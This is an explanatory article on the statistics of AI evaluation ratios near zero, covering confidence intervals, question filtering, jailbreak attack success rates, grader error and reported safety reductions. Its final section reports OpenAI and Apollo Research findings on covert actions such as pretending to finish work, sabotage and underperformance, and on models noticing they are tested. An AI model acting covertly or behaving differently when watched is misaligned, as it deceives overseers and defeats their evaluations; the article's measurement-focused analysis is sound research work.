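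A shortfall of 2.5 points is modest, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual method works when its assumptions hold. But few of their simulated rates were near zero, where the method does much worse. They also refuse to name a number of questions that makes the method safe. That seems right, because reliability near zero depends on the number of events, and a model that solves 0.1% of a 2,000-question benchmark has only two successes.

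### When the baseline count is zero

If the older model had solved none of the 200 tasks, the ratio would be undefined without the usual fix of adding a small number to every count, and its size would then depend heavily on that number. With 6 successes against 0, adding 1 gives a ratio of 7, adding 0.5 gives 13, and adding 0.1 gives 61. *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the matching confidence intervals, which in this example run from about 0.9 to 56 after adding 1 and from about 0.7 to 229 after adding 0.5. In the paper's simulations at low rates, adding 0.5 usually produced the longest and most cautious intervals. Adding 1 produced the shortest, but in some settings they contained the true ratio too rarely.

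Möller and Ahrenfeldt examined the opposite case, in which the new group has no events, as when a safeguard stops every attack in a test. The ratio is then zero and the reduction is 100%, but several methods cannot produce an interval. The bootstrap fails because resampling a group without events never creates one. For 0 events in 100 against 10 in 100, other methods give upper limits for the ratio as different as 0.31 (a reduction of at least 69%) and 0.77 (at least 23%), although some of these limits are for the odds ratio, used as a substitute. Larger groups don't remove the disagreement if events are still few. For 0 events against 10 in groups of 10,000, adding 1 to every count gives an upper limit of about 0.70, while a Bayesian calculation with uniform priors gives about 0.40.

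They object, however, to concluding that a study without events was too small to show anything. A fall from 10% to 0% is stronger evidence of an effect than a fall from 10% to 1% in a study of the same size. The same reasoning applies to a zero baseline. With 0 successes before and 6 after, a Bayesian calculation with uniform priors gives a 95% probability that the rate at least roughly doubled (a ratio above about 1.9). Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, gives more weight to rates near zero and raises that minimum to about 2.8. "At least doubled" is therefore defensible, but "13 times" mostly reflects the added half. Another option is to report only the absolute difference, which *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* lists among current recommendations.

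A zero count limits how high the true rate can plausibly be. If the true rate is p, the probability of no events in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 0 in 200, the upper limit is 1.5%. The intervals in the table above reach 1.8% or 1.9% because they are two-sided and leave only 2.5% for the upper tail. To lower the limit to 0.1%, a developer would have to run 3,000 attempts without an event.

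If attacks on a model succeeded 6 times in 200 before a safeguard and 0 times in 200 after it, the measured reduction is 100%. But by the rule of three, the true success rate after the safeguard could still be as high as 1.5%, half of the original 3%. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, tested 18 models for replies that offer comfort in place of the practical help a user asked for. On 130 scenarios designed to provoke this failure, the models' rates ranged from 0.0% to 37.7%. The ratio of the highest rate to the lowest is undefined because the lowest is zero, but the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2.3% for the best model's true rate on scenarios like these.

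Drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that nobody observed in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the result can suggest a higher frequency than the real one because it is an upper limit, not an estimate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30 and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for the harm. If a grader misses half of a model's harmful replies, the calculated limit will be about half what it should be.

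### How many attempts does it take to establish a doubling?

A standard calculation asks how large a test must be to have an 80% chance of detecting a real change, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If each model makes n independent attempts,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ is the baseline rate and p₁ the new one. Miller's more general formula reduces to this when the two models' results are unrelated and each answers every question once.

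| Baseline | Doubled rate | Attempts per model | Expected baseline successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | about 4,700 | 23 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 | 22 |
| 20% | 40% | about 80 | 16 |

Detecting a doubling takes almost 60 times as many attempts from a 0.5% baseline as from a 20% baseline. The expected number of baseline successes is similar in both cases, so a developer can plan for roughly 20 and calculate the number of attempts from that. Estimating the ratio precisely takes more attempts than detecting an increase. With 4,700 attempts per model, a 0.5% baseline and an observed ratio of exactly 2, the 95% interval would still run from about 1.2 to 3.3.

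The hypothetical test with 200 attempts could not reliably detect even a sixfold rise. Detecting a true change from 0.5% to 3% would take about 430 attempts per model, according to the formula.

### Repeated runs and shared questions

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but AI developers often reach a large number of attempts by running a model several times on each task. Suppose the 200 attempts were 10 runs on each of 20 tasks. The newer model's six successes could all come from one task that it solved in 6 of 10 runs. If the older model's single success was on the same task, each model solved only one of the 20 tasks. The developer would have learned that the newer model is more reliable on that task, but very little about other tasks.

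The loss of information depends on how similar the results within a group are. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if results from the same task are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are identical. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, uses the standard formula for the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance:

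design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of results per group. With 10 runs per task and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so 200 attempts are worth about 71 independent ones. The standard error grows by √2.8, and the interval for the sixfold ratio widens from 0.73–49 to roughly 0.2–200.

Scores can also vary more when different questions are related. Qiu used a benchmark of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants. A score on 100 problems from 100 templates typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one draw to the next, but a score on 10 variants of each of 10 templates varied by 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about as wide, so it contained the true score only about half the time. Coding tasks from the same software project were much less alike than variants of the same template. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects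 instead of at random raised the typical variation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

The usual correction is a clustered standard error, which treats each group of related questions as a unit. Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test. This correction works poorly with few groups. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small grouped tests, intervals from clustered standard errors still missed the true value too often, and only those from a Bayesian model of the groups contained it as often as intended. Qiu estimated the correlation from other results and used it to widen the ordinary interval, which brought coverage on the mathematics problems back to between 93% and 98%.

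Repeated runs still help because they reduce the noise in each task's result. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly, four runs per question halve the variance of the score, but no number of runs can remove more than two-thirds of it. The rest comes from the choice of questions, so counting ten runs on one task as ten tasks understates the uncertainty.

Pairing usually makes a comparison more precise. If both models attempt the same 200 tasks, differences in difficulty partly cancel out, and only the tasks on which the models disagree help show which is better. Suppose the newer model solves the one task the older model solved and five others. All five disagreements then favor the newer model. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and the probability that all five favor the same model would be about 6%. If the newer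 model instead solves six tasks but fails the one the older model solved, six disagreements favor it and one favors the older model. The probability of a split at least that uneven would be 12.5%.

The scores are 1 and 6 in both cases, so a reader who sees only the totals cannot tell the cases apart. Miller's paired formula gives an interval for the absolute difference of 0.3 to 4.7 points in the first case and −0.1 to 5.1 in the second. The first interval excludes zero, but the coin-toss calculation doesn't reach the conventional 5% threshold. This disagreement is another sign that the bell curve is unreliable at these counts.

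### How published comparisons hold up

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines understate standard errors by 40% to 60%, so the correct values are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. It also cites Wang's finding that paired analysis can be several times more powerful than comparing averages.

Leaderboards compare many models at once, which makes false differences more likely. Nine models make 36 pairs, and if all nine were equally good, a 5% threshold would still produce about two false differences on average. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python tool that calculates intervals, paired tests, clustered errors and sample sizes from a table of results per question. As a demonstration, the paper reanalyses the scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions.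 It applies Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold for the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the others. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points, were not statistically significant.

Each of the three gaps would pass the 5% threshold if its pair were tested alone, and fails only after the correction for 36 comparisons. Chandrahas also had only the total scores, so he could not pair the answers, and he expects that a paired analysis could find fewer doubtful gaps. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and likewise concluded that ranking claims hold up only when the analysis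 accounts for both pairing and multiple comparisons. Still, if a one-point gap remains in doubt after 14,042 questions, a 200-task test with one baseline success cannot support a precise ratio.

With counts this small, the choice of test can determine whether a result is statistically significant. Fagerland and colleagues discuss a trial of adrenaline for children in cardiac arrest, in which 7 of 34 survived for 24 hours on the standard dose and 1 of 34 on a high dose. The cautious Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.054, just above the usual threshold. Two tests they consider better give 0.028 and 0.030. The original researchers reported an odds ratio for death of 8.6, with an interval from 1.0 to 397. For 1 success in 200 attempts against 6 in 200, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.12 and a score test gives about 0.06.

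Bowyer and colleagues point out that significance tests share the assumptions of the corresponding intervals, so they are no more reliable on small samples. They see an advantage in Bayesian analysis, which can directly give the probability that one model is better than another. In the example, with uniform priors, there is about a 97% probability that the newer model has the higher success rate. If the tasks were steps in a cyberattack, that would be good reason to test further, even though the size of the increase remains almost unknown.

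## What besides a real change can produce a large ratio?

A confidence interval accounts for chance, but not for an unfair comparison. If a benchmark contains only questions the old model got wrong, or if the new model had ten tries at each question and the old one had one, more data will just narrow the interval around the wrong ratio. Mistakes by the grader (the person, program or model that decides whether a response succeeded) can also create a large ratio or hide one.

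### Choosing questions the old model failed

Suppose a benchmark's creators start with 1,000 candidate questions. The current model has no chance of solving 500 of them, a 20% chance on each of 300, and an 80% chance on each of the other 200. On one try it solves about 220, or 22%. The creators discard those and keep the 780 it failed, so its score on the finished benchmark is zero. But if they run the same model again, it will solve about 80 of the 780, or 10%, because some of its earlier failures were bad luck.

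Regression to the mean can produce a large ratio. A group selected for an extreme result tends to look less extreme when measured again, because chance contributed to the first result. For example, if a benchmark's creators keep only questions that a model failed once, the same model might score 10% on a retest. A developer who took the original zero as the baseline would then see a rise from 0% to 10% without any change to the model. A stricter filter shrinks the effect without removing it. In this example, if the creators kept only questions that the model failed four times in a row, a rerun would still score about 4%.

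Rerunning the old model doesn't remove all of the bias either, because the 780 questions are still ones it finds hard. Suppose a second model also scores 22% overall, but its strengths are unrelated to the first model's. It would solve 22% of the 780, more than twice the first model's 10%, although neither model is better. Real models tend to struggle with the same questions, so the distortion is usually smaller, but it favors whichever model the creators didn't use as a filter.

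*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), an academic benchmark, accepted an exact-answer question only if every model tested got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed this filter, and expert reviewers helped reduce these to the final 2,500.

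The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, report how four models used to filter the exam's questions scored on the finished version: 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 8.0% for o1, with margins of error of about one point or less. The exam's creators attribute these scores to noise in the models' answers and warn that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress". Guessing can also raise scores. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with five or more options, so a model that guessed at random on those and failed everything else could score up to 4.8%, which is higher than three of the four models' scores.

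Claude 4 Sonnet, which came out after the exam, scored 7.8%, or 1.9 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. The 95% interval for that ratio is about 1.5 to 2.4, so chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the increase. But the interval doesn't account for the filter, which had removed questions that the older model could answer. Some of the increase may come from that filtering, and the published scores don't show how much.

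DeepSeek R1, a model from the same period that wasn't used in the filter, provides a rough control. It scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, about the same as o1, so being left out of the filter seems to have raised a model's score by a few points at most. That could matter a lot for a rise from 4% to 8%, but it can't explain current scores. In November 2026 the top two scores on Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, were 54.8% and 46.5%. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, uses a refined 1,000-question version, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and GPT-6 Astra 64%. The top score on the original exam is 20 times GPT-4o's. The filter inflates that ratio by an unknown amount because it lowered the baseline, but most of the 52-point rise must be real.

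Removing questions that every model solves also changes ratios, though it is less risky. Artificial Analysis dropped 30 of the 70 questions in a physics benchmark because each of seven models had solved them in all five attempts, and 35 straight successes are unlikely to be luck. On the other 40 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%, a ratio of 1.18. If both models also solve all the dropped questions, their scores on the full set would be 84% and 78%, a ratio of 1.08. In either case, Claude has 1.4 times as many failures as GPT-6 Astra.

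Building a safety test from prompts that a model failed can make the model look safer on a rerun, even if it hasn't changed. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful reply to each of 9,900 prompts and a 90% chance on each of another 100. One run through all 10,000 produces about 189 harmful replies. If the developer makes a test out of those 189 prompts, the model's initial failure rate on it is 100%, but a rerun gives about 43%. A new version identical to the old one would appear to have cut failures by 57%, while the rate over all 10,000 prompts stayed at 1.9%. The effect is larger when failures are rare, because more of the selected cases are flukes (here 99 of the 189). Deliberately difficult tests, such as OpenAI's for mental-health conversations, carry this risk if the old model's own failures determine which cases are included.

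A lenient filter can even produce a test that models nearly always pass. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wanted easy questions that models sometimes get wrong. They ran five models four times on each candidate question and kept it if any of the 20 answers was wrong. A question that models get wrong only 2% of the time has a 33% chance of passing that filter. For the finished benchmark, they added variants of each question and tested newer models as well. The best five models scored between 96% and 98% on single tries.

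### Comparing results from unlike conditions

The failure rates of those five models also depended heavily on the definition of success. The models failed 0% of the time when one correct answer in several tries was enough, and 2% to 4% of the time on single tries. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated runs and close variants of a question, the average failure rate was about 14%. A developer who switched from this strictest definition to single tries would appear to have cut failures by more than two-thirds without changing the model.

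Comparisons of attack success rates often have this problem. An attack success rate is the share of attempts in a given test that succeed in making a model break its rules. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that each published rate is only an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests the test covers, what the attacker can do, and how the testers combine several tries into one result.

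They then set out two conditions that together make a comparison of rates meaningful. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, requires that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing. For example, we can't conclude that a medical treatment is better than the standard one because its two-year survival rate is higher than the standard treatment's three-year rate. The second, measurement validity, requires that the published rates accurately measure those probabilities. A large sample can't make up for a failure of either condition.

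In one published comparison, a new attack method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older one on 31%. The researchers generated 392 responses to each request with the new method and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, but generated only one with the older method. If a single response succeeds with probability p, and the responses are independent, the chance of at least one success in k responses is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

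| Success rate on one try | At least one success in 10 | In 50 | In 392 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | almost 100% |

Near the floor, ten tries multiply the rate by almost ten. The attack itself is no better in any column of the table.

The average success rate on one try doesn't determine the rate over many tries. Suppose one model always complies with 20% of harmful requests and never with the rest, while another has a 20% chance of complying with any request on each try. Both have a success rate of 20% on one try, but after 49 tries the first is still at 20% and the second is at almost 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this when they repeated the published experiment with 100 requests. Under most settings the single-try rate stayed near 20%, but the rate for the best of 49 responses rose as the settings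 made responses more varied. This happened because more requests went from having practically no chance of success to having a small chance.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how well an attacker could do with no attack method. An earlier study had compared 17 methods, most of which had about 50 tries per request, with a baseline of one try at the unaltered request. On one of the safest models in that study, the baseline succeeded on 31% of requests and the best method on 88%, a ratio of 2.8. Chouldechova's group sent the same unaltered requests 50 times each, with settings that gave varied responses, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of them. Against that baseline, the ratio is 1.06. The group used a different grader, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but a grader would have to be very different to restore the original gap.

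Real attackers can try again, so a many-try rate may be the better guide to what a determined person could achieve. A single-try rate is more useful for estimating how often an ordinary harmful request gets through. Either can support a ratio, as long as both sides of the comparison use the same one.

One simple validity problem is a harmful-request test that contains harmless requests. The 160 requests in the study of 17 methods included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues also judged ten requests about political activities, and found that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven, and be clearly acceptable in two. Such items raise the baseline and can hide a real improvement. Suppose 30 of 100 requests are harmless and both models answer them, while the number answered among the other 70 falls from 7 to 1. That is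 a sevenfold reduction, but the overall compliance rate falls only from 37% to 31%.

Small technical choices can also affect the ratio. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one attack method against one model, using several set-ups that a competent researcher might have chosen. The attack succeeded 71% to 85% of the time when the model had its standing instructions, and 47% of the time without them. The ratio of 85% to 47% is 1.8, but the odds ratio is 6.4. If that odds ratio held at a lower baseline, which nobody has established, the same difference in set-up would raise a 1% success rate to 6%.

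Beyer and colleagues also complain that researchers often test on different subsets of the same dataset, some with as few as 40 prompts, and document the selection poorly or not at all. A published rate for an old safeguard may therefore come from easier or harder prompts than the rate for a new one, even when the papers name the same dataset.

Differences in computing budget can also inflate ratios on capability tests. According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the company's combined index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much per task. Comparing an old model at low effort with a new one at high effort would include that two-thirds gain even if the models were identical. Changing the test has a similar effect. When Artificial Analysis replaced several of the benchmarks in its index in October 2026, the gap between the best model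 and the best open-weight one went from 3 points to 12. Anyone who read the two versions as one series would think the gap had quadrupled.

Readers often can't tell whether two results were measured under similar conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently define attack success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the accompanying code. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) audited 628 AI papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once.

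### Errors by the grader

Many developers use a language model as the grader because people are slow and expensive. A grader makes two kinds of mistake, so two numbers describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real events that it counts. The false-positive rate is the share of non-events that it wrongly counts, and one minus this rate is called specificity. On average,

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate).

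Suppose a safeguard cuts the rate of harmful replies fivefold, from 0.5% to 0.1%, and the grader catches 90% of harmful replies but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The table shows the results for 100,000 replies.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 500 | 100 |
| Harmful replies that the grader counts | 450 | 90 |
| Harmless replies that it counts by mistake | 995 | 999 |
| Total counted | 1,445 | 1,089 |
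| Observed rate | 1.4% | 1.1% |

The true reduction is 80%, but the developer would report about 25% because false positives add almost the same amount to both rates. If the grader made no false positives but still missed a tenth of the harmful replies, the observed rates would be 0.45% and 0.09%, still a fivefold fall.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect grader overstates low rates and understates high ones. For the grader in the table, the switch happens at a true rate of 9%. In their example, a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30% overstates any accuracy below 75%, and would score a model that is always wrong at 30%.

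Grading errors can create a large ratio only if their rates differ between the two models. Equal error rates pull the ratio towards one. Suppose both models give harmful replies 0.1% of the time and the grader catches all of them, but it also marks as harmful 1% of the old model's long, careful refusals and 0.1% of the new model's short ones. The observed rates would be about 1.1% and 0.2%, an apparent 5.5-fold fall with no change in safety.

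Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which two graders often mistook a type of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models. A single accuracy figure for the grader doesn't rule out such differences between models. In one of their illustrations, the grader is 80% accurate on each of two systems whose true rate is 50%, but it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. They recommend publishing the grader's error rates separately for each model and each attack method.

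Adding test questions doesn't correct for a grader that favors some systems over others. Anand analyzed 350,000 gradings and measured how much of the variation came from the systems, the questions and the graders. On MT-Bench, a test of chat replies, two graders with 30 questions were as reliable as one grader with 77. One grader could not reach a slightly higher standard of reliability with any number of questions. This limit was less severe when he used only current models as graders. It almost disappeared when the graders chose between two replies instead of scoring each separately, but then a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first.

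### Correcting for the grader

If the error rates are known, the formula for the observed rate can be solved for the true one. Rogan and Gladen published the result in 1978:

corrected rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

In the example, (1.445% − 1%) ÷ 0.89 gives 0.5%, and (1.089% − 1%) ÷ 0.89 gives 0.1%, so the correction recovers the fivefold fall. In practice, researchers have to estimate the error rates from a calibration set, a sample of replies that both people and the grader have judged. If the calibration set contains 1,000 harmless replies and the true false-positive rate is 1%, the grader might easily make 8 or 12 mistakes instead of 10. The next table applies the correction to the same observed rates with slightly different estimates.

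| Estimated false-positive rate | Corrected rate before | Corrected rate after | Apparent fall | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.72% | 0.32% | 2.2-fold | 0.40 points |
| 1% | 0.50% | 0.10% | 5-fold | 0.40 points |
| 1.05% | 0.44% | 0.04% | 10-fold | 0.40 points |
| 1.2% | 0.28% | below zero | undefined | 0.40 points |

The ratio is unstable because the correction subtracts one small number from another that is nearly equal. The absolute difference hardly changes, because the correction subtracts the same false-positive rate from both models' results. If that rate is the same for both models, a developer can know the absolute improvement quite well and have almost no idea of the relative one.

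Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁] ÷ (s − f)².

Here p is the observed rate in n test replies, θ is the corrected rate, f is the false-positive rate, s is the sensitivity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful replies in the calibration set. When θ is close to zero, the sensitivity term almost vanishes, while the false-positive term counts in full. Increasing n reduces only the first term. Even with unlimited test replies, people would have to label about 200,000 harmless replies to reduce the standard error of the 0.1% rate to 0.025 points.

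Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot sample first, such as ten replies of each kind, then spending the rest of the budget on whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty. When rates are near zero, that will nearly always be the harmless replies. Their method makes the best use of a fixed number of labels, but it doesn't make 200,000 labels affordable.

A poor grader makes the denominator of the correction small, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that intervals can then become much wider. If the sensitivity equals the false-positive rate, the grader's verdicts contain no information and the correction requires division by zero, a case that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes. The ratio in the example is unstable even though the grader is good, with a denominator of 0.89.

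The correction can depend on only a few errors, as it did in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). The researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge whether points raised by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly matched 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones. The false-positive rate of 3.2% is based on those three mistakes, and its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 9%. The researchers included this uncertainty in their final intervals and acknowledged that the correction assumes constant accuracy across all 65,704 pairs in the full set. If similar pairs had been very rare, the intervals would have been too wide to support a ratio.

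PPI++ (from "prediction-powered inference") is an alternative to Rogan and Gladen's correction. It starts with the rate that people found in the calibration set, then adds a fraction of the difference between the grader's rate on the test and its rate on the calibration set, choosing the fraction that reduces the variance most. This often gives narrower intervals than Rogan and Gladen's correction, but the starting rate is unreliable when the true rate is near zero. If the true rate is 0.1%, a random calibration set of 500 replies has a 61% chance of containing no harmful replies. Researchers could add harmful replies on purpose, but Lee and colleagues show that such methods can become biased when the calibration set contains a different mix of replies from the test. Rogan and Gladen's correction avoids that bias if the grader's error rates stay the same.

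### Telling the causes apart

The simplest check is to rerun the old model on the same questions, first under its original conditions and then with the new model's number of tries, budget, tools, prompts and grader. Suppose the old model scored 0% when the creators chose the questions, 10% on a rerun, and 25% with the new model's tools, while the new model scored 30%. The rise from 0% to 10% is regression to the mean, the next 15 points come from the tools, and only the last 5 points can be credited to the new model.

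The rerun has to generate new answers. When Anand first tried to measure how consistent his graders were, the service he used returned a stored copy of the earlier answer 99.8% of the time, which made the graders look perfectly consistent. Detailed records are a poor substitute for running the model again. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments because the logs from earlier work weren't detailed enough to recalculate the rates.

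Fresh questions can expose the bias that remains after a rerun. In the example with 1,000 candidates, two equally good models scored 10% and 22% on the filtered questions, but both would score about 22% on new, unfiltered ones. Fresh questions also guard against a new model having trained on the public ones. Humanity's Last Exam lists later models separately because their developers had access to the questions. The benchmark also has a private set for detecting this problem, but Scale Labs doesn't publish scores on it.

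Checking the replies that the grader counted as harmful corrects for grader error with far fewer judgments than estimating its false-positive rate. In the safeguard example, 31% of the counted replies are really harmful before the change and 8% after it, so people who checked 500 from each model would find about 156 and 41 harmful ones. Multiplying each model's harmful share by its observed rate recovers the fivefold fall, with a 95% interval of about 3.6 to 7. This takes 1,000 judgments instead of hundreds of thousands.

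This check can't find harmful replies that the grader missed. Missed replies don't affect the ratio if the grader misses the same share from both models, but it may miss a larger share of the new model's. A random sample of uncounted replies is unlikely to help, since only about 50 in 98,555 replies are harmful even before the change. Testers can give the grader replies from each model that people have identified as harmful, and count how many the grader catches.

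## What do reported cuts in jailbreaks, covert actions and harmful replies show?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported large relative reductions in bad behavior by their models. Sometimes they also give the rates before and after the change, and sometimes they give only the percentage reduction.

### Covert actions: from 13% to 0.4%

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported a roughly thirtyfold fall in covert actions by two of the company's models, o3 and o4-mini. A model acts covertly when it deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to a task, for example by pretending to have finished its work. OpenAI did the study with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. They used covert actions as a stand-in for scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others.

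The researchers wrote a short set of rules against deception and trained the models to reason about them before acting. The training covered only one kind of covert behavior, secretly breaking rules, according to Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The tests were much broader, with 26 evaluations and more than 180 environments in which lying, sabotage or deliberate underperformance could help a model reach a goal. The last row of the table comes from a separate OpenAI test made of conversations that resemble ordinary ChatGPT use.

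| Test | Before | After | Fall | Difference | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 32.5-fold | 12.6 points | 97% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 29-fold | 8.4 points | 97% |
| Deception in ChatGPT-like conversations | 31.4% | 14.2% | 2.2-fold | 17.2 points | 55% |

The baselines of 13% and 8.7% are well above zero, but the new rates are close to it. A thirtyfold fall is the old rate divided by the new one, so small differences in the new rate change the result a lot. A reported 0.3% could be anything from 0.25% to 0.35% before rounding, so o4-mini's fall could be anywhere from 25-fold to 35-fold. When the researchers gave the trained o4-mini further training in skills such as coding, its rate rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. Measured from the original 8.7%, the fall shrank from 29-fold to 11-fold, although the model had lost only half a percentage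 point of an 8.4-point improvement.

Neither OpenAI nor Apollo Research gives the number of runs in its summary of the study. At a rate of 0.4%, 2,500 runs would produce ten covert actions on average. The average also doesn't show where the remaining failures are. If all 26 evaluations have equal weight, o3 could average 0.4% with a rate of about 10% on one of them and zero on the rest. Both organizations report that rare but serious failures remained, including some in which a model ignored the rules or misrepresented them.

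Part of the fall in covert actions may have come from models recognizing that they were in a test. After the training, the share of samples in which the model mentioned this in its written reasoning rose from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini and from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning, and less common when they added them.

Still, these remarks are too rare to explain the whole fall. Even if every additional sample that mentioned a test would otherwise have contained a covert action, that would account for about 2.2 of the 12.6 points for o3 and 4.6 of the 8.4 for o4-mini. But a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, and these figures don't show how often that happens. The problem may also get worse. In a separate training run aimed only at capabilities, the share of samples with such remarks rose from 2.0%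 to 20.6%.

The improvement on ChatGPT-like conversations is much smaller as a ratio, at 2.2-fold, but the largest in absolute terms. OpenAI warns that it measured this test differently, so the results aren't directly comparable, and says it doesn't fully understand why the reduction wasn't larger. The 2.2-fold figure is probably a better starting point for predicting how much more honest ChatGPT would become, because the thirtyfold one comes from situations that researchers designed to make deception useful.

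### Undesired replies: down 65% to 80%

A month later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described an update to ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5. OpenAI measured the share of replies that don't fully comply with its guidelines, such as not affirming delusions. It estimated that in real traffic these replies fell by 65% for people with signs of psychosis or mania, 65% in conversations about suicide or self-harm, and about 80% where users showed signs of unhealthy emotional reliance on the model.

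OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate for any of these cuts. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 40% to 14%, which is 260 fewer undesired replies per 1,000, or a fall from 2% to 0.7%, which is 13 fewer.

The company did publish both scores for three difficult tests, each with more than 1,000 conversations. It reported the share of compliant replies, and the failure rates in this table are 100% minus that share.

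| Test | Compliant before | Compliant after | Failures before | Failures after | Difference | Relative reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 73% | 8% | 65 points | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 23% | 9% | 14 points | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 50% | 3% | 47 points | 94% |

The 65-point difference in the first row matches the 65% reduction in real traffic only by coincidence. The test results don't predict the traffic results very well. For psychosis and mania, failures fell by 89% on the test and 65% in traffic. For suicide and self-harm, the two reductions are close, at 61% and 65%, but the traffic figure also includes the effect of other safeguards that OpenAI introduced.

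OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives what appear to be the first and third of these results to one more decimal place. Failures on emotional reliance fall from 49.3% to 2.4%, a more than 20-fold drop, compared with about 17-fold using the rounded figures. According to the addendum, OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and error rates on them don't represent average traffic. OpenAI got its baseline by running the older model on the finished tests, which removes some but not all of the bias from that selection.

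The update made a few results slightly worse, and because the failure rates were near zero, these small changes could look alarming as relative increases. On image prompts about illicit activities, the failure rate rose from 1.0% to 1.4%, a relative increase of 40%. On image prompts about planning attacks, it rose from zero to 0.5%, so the relative increase is undefined. The addendum doesn't give the number of prompts in these tests, and 0.5% could be a single reply in 200.

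OpenAI also asked clinicians to rate more than 1,800 replies. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies than with GPT-4o, depending on the topic, but OpenAI again gave no starting rates. Because GPT-4o is an older model than the one used for comparison above, these percentages have a different baseline. The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. If their errors affected both models equally, the true reductions were larger than the measured ones.

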